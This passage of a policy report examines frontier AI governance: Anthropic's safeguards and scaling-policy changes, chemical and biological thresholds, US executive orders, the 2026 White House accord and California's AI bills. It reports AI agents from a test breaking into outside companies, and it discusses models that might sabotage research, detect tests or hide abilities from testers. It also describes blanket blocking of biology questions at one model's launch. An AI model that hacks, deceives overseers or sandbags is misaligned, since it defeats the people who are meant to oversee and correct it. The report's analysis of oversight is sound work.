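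- Access controls determine who may use a model with weaker filters.
- Classifiers check requests and answers in real time and can interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks, for example by retraining the classifiers.

Anthropic also manually vets users who get exemptions, pays people who report universal jailbreaks, and hires outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

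The security measures protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run without any classifiers. ASL-3 security has to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

The weapons threat model also shaped what Anthropic left out of its security standard. A revision on 14 May 2025, just before the release, excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the harm it feared required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier route to this than theft. This reasoning makes more sense if the danger is thousands of novices, a few of whom want to kill, than if it is one capable state laboratory. In March, the company had also dropped a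 commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published in May, criticized changes of this kind.

Anthropic also took eleven months to find a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so nobody was likely to notice.

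Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere. An if-then rule depends on a company knowing whether its safeguards are on, which Anthropic did not know for most of a year.

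### Version 3.0 and the dropped pledge

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone.

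Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures match theirs.

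"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers would not trigger either commitment. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

The argument about competitors is a reasonable case for the change, and a pause by one company could easily make things worse. But Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had caused that problem. An unconditional promise also gives employees and governments something to rely on. Whatever the new policy's merits, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a point when he complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made important decisions based on the old promises.

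In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is an improvement over a list of safeguards, because a company can have every safeguard on its list and still take a large risk.

### CB-1 and CB-2

The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

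A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic responds by maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections.

A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise a well-resourced team currently needs to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Such a team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The model's contribution is judged against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't become harder to reach just because earlier models were already helpful.

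Anthropic adopted this wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, replacing a version that covered models that could "significantly help" such teams. Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift but did not reach CB-2. The Next Web points out that the August risk report reached much the same conclusion about Anthropic's models.

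The models may well have crossed the old threshold as it was worded. Anthropic says it changed the threshold to track the threat more closely, and the new one is clearer, since the old phrase "significantly help" could describe a good literature search. But a company that redefines a threshold just as its models approach it should expect suspicion, and an outside body would be better placed to make such a change.

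The system cards are more definite about CB-1. According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic concluded in the April card for Mythos Preview that the model had probably crossed this threshold. The model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic also judged that the later Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees but finds the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. In an automated test of RNA design, people had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens of text, which would cost about $50 at the price of the related Fable 5.1. The critique estimates that people had two to ten times more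 resources. If so, the test may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get out of the model.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders would struggle to verify some of the strongest benchmark results.

The CB-2 judgement only partly determines what customers can do with a model, because Anthropic sometimes restricts models further than a threshold requires. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Blocking nearly everything avoids having to judge intent, but it makes the model almost useless to biologists. Anthropic has since loosened those restrictions.

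### Why radiological and nuclear weapons dropped out

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards of 2025 addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that year's thresholds had names such as CBRN-3. The 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Of these weapons, Anthropic's June proposals to governments name only biological ones. The proposals also name cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

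The most likely explanation is that AI changes the danger least where the main obstacle is getting the materials. A chatbot can't supply enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments guard both closely. Much of the weapons knowledge is also secret, so a private company can't easily test whether a model has it. Radioactive material scattered by a conventional explosive could cause panic and an expensive clean-up, but it can't reproduce as a pathogen can.

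Gupta and colleagues' study at Amazon complicates this view, since it found material uplift only in radiological plans. The narrowing is still defensible for a policy about catastrophes on the scale of COVID-19. But it would be a poor reason for a company to stop testing for radiological help altogether, because an attack can be well worth preventing even if it isn't a global catastrophe.

### Thresholds without an attacker

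Researchers can specify a test for whether a model has reached CB-1. It would compare how well someone with a science degree could make a known weapon with the model and without it. The trials with harmless viruses and written plans approximate this test.

The threshold for automated research is harder to test. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had probably caused the rate of AI progress to double. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

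The July 2026 version adds that AI must speed progress up compared with the past, not merely compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a fourfold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The threshold isn't met, even though the tools have a large effect. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the policy drops the comparison between having AI and not having it, which is what makes a weapons trial informative.

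Measurement is already failing here. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out the research threshold in force at the time required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, models scored so well on its clearest tests that the tests could no longer distinguish better ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays an excerpt of Anthropic's stock-market filing, which told investors that the company may soon reach the threshold and that it hadn't always recognised faster progress immediately in the past.

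METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The risk may still have been very low.

Misalignment risk is even harder to assess. Under the policy, Anthropic considers whether AI systems with wide access and some skill at subterfuge could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Nobody would have told the model to commit this sabotage, and a model might behave well in a test because it detects the test. Researchers also can't run the same company with and without a saboteur and compare the results.

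Anthropic therefore argues the case claim by claim. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. This is close to a safety case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in an earlier report of this type, on Claude Opus 4.6, generally clearly presented, but wanted more analysis in places.

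The final ratings still depend on judgement. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the summer's hacking incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft using internal messages and documents. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and said senior staff disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic was admirably open in publishing this. But a review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence about misalignment, since a misaligned model might write a misleading one.

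### Other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the same if-then approach. The table describes OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version. OpenAI said this August that it was rewriting its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | CBRN |
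| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | Research topic, no threshold | Exploratory approach |
| Main levels | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Before release | Arguments in system cards and risk reports | Safeguards at High | Safety case review |
| Internal use | Risk reports on some models | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safety case review for some large-scale use |

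Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and after this summer that is its oddest feature. The misalignment threshold covers agents that attack on their own initiative, but only if their sabotage could make a global catastrophe more likely.

### Do the levels measure catastrophic risk?

Critics object that these levels measure only whether a model's abilities cross a threshold, not the risk the levels are supposed to control. That risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, whether they could get materials, and how many people an attack would kill.

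If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds an average of one successful attack per century when ten groups try each year, and one per year when a thousand try. The model is at the same level in both cases, though the added danger is a hundred times greater in the second. Words such as "low" don't help much either, because outsiders can't tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means the risk has grown by half or tenfold.

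The tests are a further problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined companies' model cards and found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch defends these questions as the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison across companies and whose published results outsiders can clearly interpret. But the results of the laboratory trial are a reason not to treat scores on these questions as a measure of what a novice can do.

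Outside review could help with the parts that outsiders can't interpret. SecureBio, which designed the Virology Capabilities Test, has published an assessment of a recent Anthropic risk report. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 card recommends the same arrangement for major releases, in which an assessor sees all the private data behind a judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes conclusions. Anthropic disclosed no such review of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers.

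SecureBio says it discloses its funding and never accepts money that depends on the result. These are good rules. But SecureBio helped create the methods of the field it is reviewing, so assessors from elsewhere would also be useful, perhaps from government laboratories with access to classified information.

Anthropic argues in its defence that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It used to define levels with fixed lists of controls, but found them too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and hopes that outside bodies will eventually judge whether these arguments are adequate. An imperfect test can also work well as a warning. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards, for example, without having to calculate the probability of an epidemic.

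This defence succeeds for CB-1, where the response to doubt is to turn on protections that Anthropic already has. These protections also seem to be improving. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of finding at least as many serious jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants combined, though the company judged the result itself. The defence is weaker for the other thresholds, where the right response to doubt might be to stop training. Anthropic now promises to delay only for models that cross the automated-research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards.

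### Training and internal use

A policy built around malicious customers mainly covers release and theft, and gives little guidance on what a company may train or how it may use a model internally. Anthropic's first risk report didn't cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk, although it came out while the platforms' filters were still off.

The 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had in mind didn't justify ASL-3, and downgraded them to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. Anthropic dropped the pledge in 2026, which removed the clearest limit on training.

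The current policy applies to some internal models. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose misalignment or automation risks well beyond those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The August report therefore covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

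Thirty days is a long time for a fast-moving agent. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and Hugging Face decided to cut off the agents only six days later. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but the policy doesn't require it to publish a safety case first. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation has no binding provisions on internal use.

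Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced a six-week delay in developing new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. The company will review the delay in January and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said the decision wasn't a response to any incident. The excerpted account doesn't tie it to a threshold either, and Anthropic can end the delay when it chooses.

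## US federal policy from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 White House accord

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company could drop because it was voluntary, the order bound AI companies until President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Since then the government has mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, and it has concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Federal policy hardly addressed loss of control again until AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026.

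### One definition for both framings

Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), these are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that they do, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition includes three examples of such tasks:

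- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make or use CBRN weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The first example is uplift, the central worry in the CBRN framing. The third is a step in the loss-of-control chain. Any one of the examples was enough for a model to count, so an official who feared anthrax and an official who feared an AI takeover could support the same rule without agreeing on which danger was worse. A model also counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards.

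The definition covered the cause of harm that the existential-risk framing warns about, but it set a much lower threshold for the scale of that harm. A model can pose a serious risk to public safety without threatening human survival. The wording also doesn't specify who evades control. It is presumably the model, but a person who used AI to hide from regulators might also fit.

The rest of the order gave more attention to the weapons threat than to the existential one. CBRN threats had their own subsection, which focused particularly on biology. It commissioned two studies and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and it required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow the framework. Evasion of human control had no comparable programme and appeared mainly in the tests companies had to report, which included tests of whether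 a model could replicate itself.

### The reporting duty and the compute thresholds

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were building dual-use foundation models, or meant to, had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it
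- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

This required a company to tell the government if its tests found something frightening, but the company could still release the model without the government's permission.

The order used computation to decide who had to report, because a model can't be tested before it exists. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are individual calculations such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions.

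Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The cutoff was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological one in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Real training is slower, but the biological threshold was still a thousand times lower, so much smaller biological models counted.

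The order doesn't explain either number. Some gap between them is reasonable, because nearly all the computation used to train a model on genomes goes toward the subject that worries biosecurity experts, while a chatbot is also trained on many unrelated subjects. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed the biological models.

Biden's order did the least about open-weight models, requiring only a public consultation and a report, although the CBRN framing provides a strong argument for restricting them.

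### From safety to security

In its July 2026 briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security since the rescission. It uses "safety" for work such as making AI systems follow human values, and "security" for protecting those systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

The change is clearest in the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

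The word "demonstrable" favours the CBRN framing. Researchers can run an uplift trial, but in June 2025 nobody could point to a swarm of AI agents that had attacked a company on its own initiative. A year later they could, so by Lutnick's standard the center now has good reason to pay attention to loss of control. But if Ord is right that existential risks allow no second chances, limiting tests to demonstrated risks is dangerous, because the first demonstration might be the catastrophe itself.

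Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still funds alignment research and studies how agents behave when nobody has told them to attack. The new name didn't require Britain to drop this work, because an AI system that evades its operators' control is a security problem in the ordinary sense.

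The American center's funding may matter more than its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

In July 2025 Trump's administration published its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It was tougher on biology than Biden's order. Both made DNA screening a condition of federal research money, but Biden's order would have accepted a supplier's attestation that it complied, while the plan called for ways to enforce the requirement. The plan also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company couldn't simply try another.

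A funding condition binds only recipients of federal money, so it doesn't directly restrain a terrorist. It works indirectly, by giving suppliers that want university business a reason to screen, but a supplier that doesn't need those customers could still sell to anyone.

The plan kept part of the alignment agenda, namely some research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, largely because the armed forces can't rely on systems that behave unpredictably. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with its stated concerns about biological weapons.

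### The June 2026 order

Trump's next major order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, narrowed the focus further. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities alone (Executive Office of the President, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

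Under the order, developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The access period is tied to a planned release, so it wouldn't have covered the OpenAI research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The order's section on crime has a similar gap. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it works well against a criminal who uses an agent but poorly when nobody wanted the agent to attack.

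Besides seeking voluntary cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Evidently, officials who reject licensing in principle will still intervene when they think a particular model is dangerous enough. This may be worse for companies than a published rule, because they can't tell in advance what will trigger an intervention.

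The published rules are also incomplete, because the framework for reviewing models is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. This seems right, since it is hard to see why the review procedure should be secret, even if a test question about hacking may need to be.

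### The accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies develop large models.

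The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The preamble makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and the accord then sets out four "layers of controls and audits."

Under the first layer, which has most of the substance, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and "alignment" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" while training and deploying them. It is also to make sure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

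The accord names the same threats Lutnick listed in 2025 and omits radiological and nuclear weapons, as do Anthropic's current thresholds. The word "alignment" is more surprising in a document Trump signed. Grammatically, it applies to the named threats, so the accord might not cover a model that quietly sabotaged safety research, though "areas like" could be read more broadly. The part about hacking plainly responds to the summer's incidents. It covers a model that breaks into a company, but not one that deceives its overseers without breaking into anything, a case Biden's third example would have covered.

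Including training improves on policies that begin at release. But the OpenAI agents attacked during a test, which is strictly speaking neither training nor deployment. Hopefully no company will use that distinction to exclude tests.

In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the tests continue, so the team's authority matters at least as much as its existence. The accord doesn't give the team the power to stop a training run.

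The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company could pass this audit without being safe, because a weak control can also operate as intended. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor.

The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors. It could be the most useful of the four if executives don't soften the reports before directors see them. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

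The companies also agree to meet to develop standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord sets no capability thresholds or penalties and doesn't require companies to report incidents to the government. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

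Trump has denied any concern that AI could cause human extinction, but Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked stock-market prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both Trump and Amodei could sign the accord because it names causes of harm without mentioning how bad the harm could get. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named extinction but not its cause. The accord's approach is more practical for an auditor, who can check whether a model hacks systems but not whether it might end the world. But the accord gives companies no reason to treat an existential danger more strictly than a costly break-in.

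The title adds some confusion because it doesn't refer to superintelligence in the researchers' sense. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". He has since said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The federal term may now cover ordinary AI such as spam filters, so any law about superintelligence in the researchers' sense will have to define it carefully.

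### What the government has done since

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump chose Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force's report to the president is due after 120 days, around mid-February 2027.

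The Force's remit is broader than the June order's. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity, the water supply, energy and financial services among the Force's subjects, along with the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also directs the Force to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

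A duty to report incidents would restore part of what Trump rescinded in 2025, but officials would learn of an attack only after it had happened. Biden's order required companies to report training plans and test results before anything had gone wrong. Incident reports would still be valuable, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a central register of unexplained attacks might have helped it find out sooner. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and the next president could indeed abolish it as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order.

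A memorandum of 13 October created the Justice Department's own task force, which was announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits, recommend priorities, and act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force.

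This threat model is almost entirely about misuse, as one would expect from prosecutors. The planned guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures is the part most likely to help against accidents, because a company that expects prosecutors to examine its internal controls has a reason to improve them, whether it is worried about misuse or accidents.

The testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has meanwhile become weaker. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier report that three senior officials would move there.

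Being close to the president could bring the center money and influence, but it could also make its findings easier to suppress. Outsiders can't tell whether a center that publishes nothing has benefited or had its findings suppressed. The White House hasn't explained how it will monitor the accord, so for now the companies' own auditors are the main check.

Congress may take more interest next year. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the technology companies. They could also pass a bill to make the accord law, though Trump could veto it.

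### Does weapons talk hide military AI?

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the focus on hypothetical CBRN attacks has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. These uses can kill civilians now. Compute thresholds and limits on publishing model weights do little to prevent this, because the danger comes partly from personal data in commercial models and from flaws that those models bring into military systems. They propose keeping commercial models and personal data out of military AI.

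The federal government worries about terrorists using chatbots, but it is giving similar models to its own soldiers and spies. Biden's 2023 order excluded AI used in national security systems from its guidelines on red-team testing. Three days after signing the June 2026 order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

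One reply is that Biden's order addressed the subject by commissioning a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses, including risk management where those uses could affect people's rights or safety. Trump's memorandum likewise calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Another reply is that a bad targeting system might kill thousands of people, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions, so a government can reasonably give the pandemic special attention even if it is much less likely.

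The critics are right about the gap, but their explanation for it is less convincing. Governments exempt their armed forces from many civilian rules, and the European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems. Even if nobody had ever mentioned AI-made viruses, the Pentagon would probably have kept its targeting software away from civilian regulators. The two concerns also don't conflict, since a government could both screen DNA orders and restrict automated targeting.

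Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice makes a related criticism that is harder to answer. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The confidential review framework and the silent testing center are examples of that secrecy.

### Did compute replace a definition of harm?

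The paper *The LLM Mirage* argues that policymakers who set compute thresholds used compute as a proxy for a harm they had never defined. Without a definition of what it means for AI to be weaponised, nobody can judge whether a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high or too low, and officials can move it whenever their priorities change.

The computation threshold has no direct connection to danger. A small model trained on the right data might be more useful to an attacker than a huge one trained on novels. Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models every year.

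In defence of Biden's order, its three examples did describe the harms, at least roughly. The compute threshold only determined who had to report, so it didn't need to be accurate, and a company knows how much compute it will use before training starts. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the company has to do some extra paperwork. The lower biological threshold also shows that the drafters knew specialised models could be dangerous at a smaller size.

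The objection would be much stronger against a law that used compute to decide which models a company may build or export, because a mistake could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. It also has some force against the order itself, because "serious risk" and "substantially lowering" are vague, and the order doesn't specify how much uplift is too much.

Trump's June 2026 order measures cyber capability directly instead of using compute, as critics of compute thresholds might wish. This may be more accurate than Biden's crude public threshold, but the benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't tell where the line is or whether officials have moved it.

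### What this framing made possible

Federal documents have changed a good deal in three years:

| Document | Dangers it names | Loss of control | Binding on AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Evasion of human control | Yes, a duty to report |
| Testing center's remit, June 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical | Not named | No |
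| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and explosives | Research on control | No, though it sets conditions on research funding |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Not named | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical | Alignment and unintended hacking | No |

The weapons framing preserved some safety policy under a president who regards most AI regulation as a threat to American leadership. Stricter DNA screening, government testing for cyber and biological risks, early access to new models, and prosecution of people who hack with AI all address threats from a plausible enemy. None of them requires an American company to slow down, so a politician can support them while promising to beat China. The suspension imposed on Anthropic's model shows that the framing can also justify coercion, at least when the danger is cyberattacks.

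It left out most measures governing what companies do before they release a model. No federal rule now requires a company to report a large training run, let alone write a safety case for testing a dangerous model internally. The administration is enthusiastic about open-weight models, and nobody in it has proposed comparably strong limits on them. Some states have passed their own laws to address this gap.

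Alignment returned to federal policy in September only because agents had broken into real companies, so the accord covers that kind of failure. If a model learned to hide its abilities from its testers without accessing anyone else's computers, its developer would still decide what to do about it.

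## California's frontier AI laws and the EU code of practice

California can fill part of the gap in federal policy because much of the AI industry is there. Governor Gavin Newsom counts 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. The legislature has passed two frontier AI bills, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The European Union has an AI Act, with a code of practice for companies that make the most capable models.

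### Two definitions from California

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), while the later law, SB 53, concerns "catastrophic risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy). The definitions of the two terms differ in almost every phrase.

| | SB 1047, "critical harm" | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" |
| --- | --- | --- |
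| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Attacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Other conduct | With limited oversight, anything that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | With no meaningful oversight, anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
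| Evading control | Not listed | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing |
| Scale | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |

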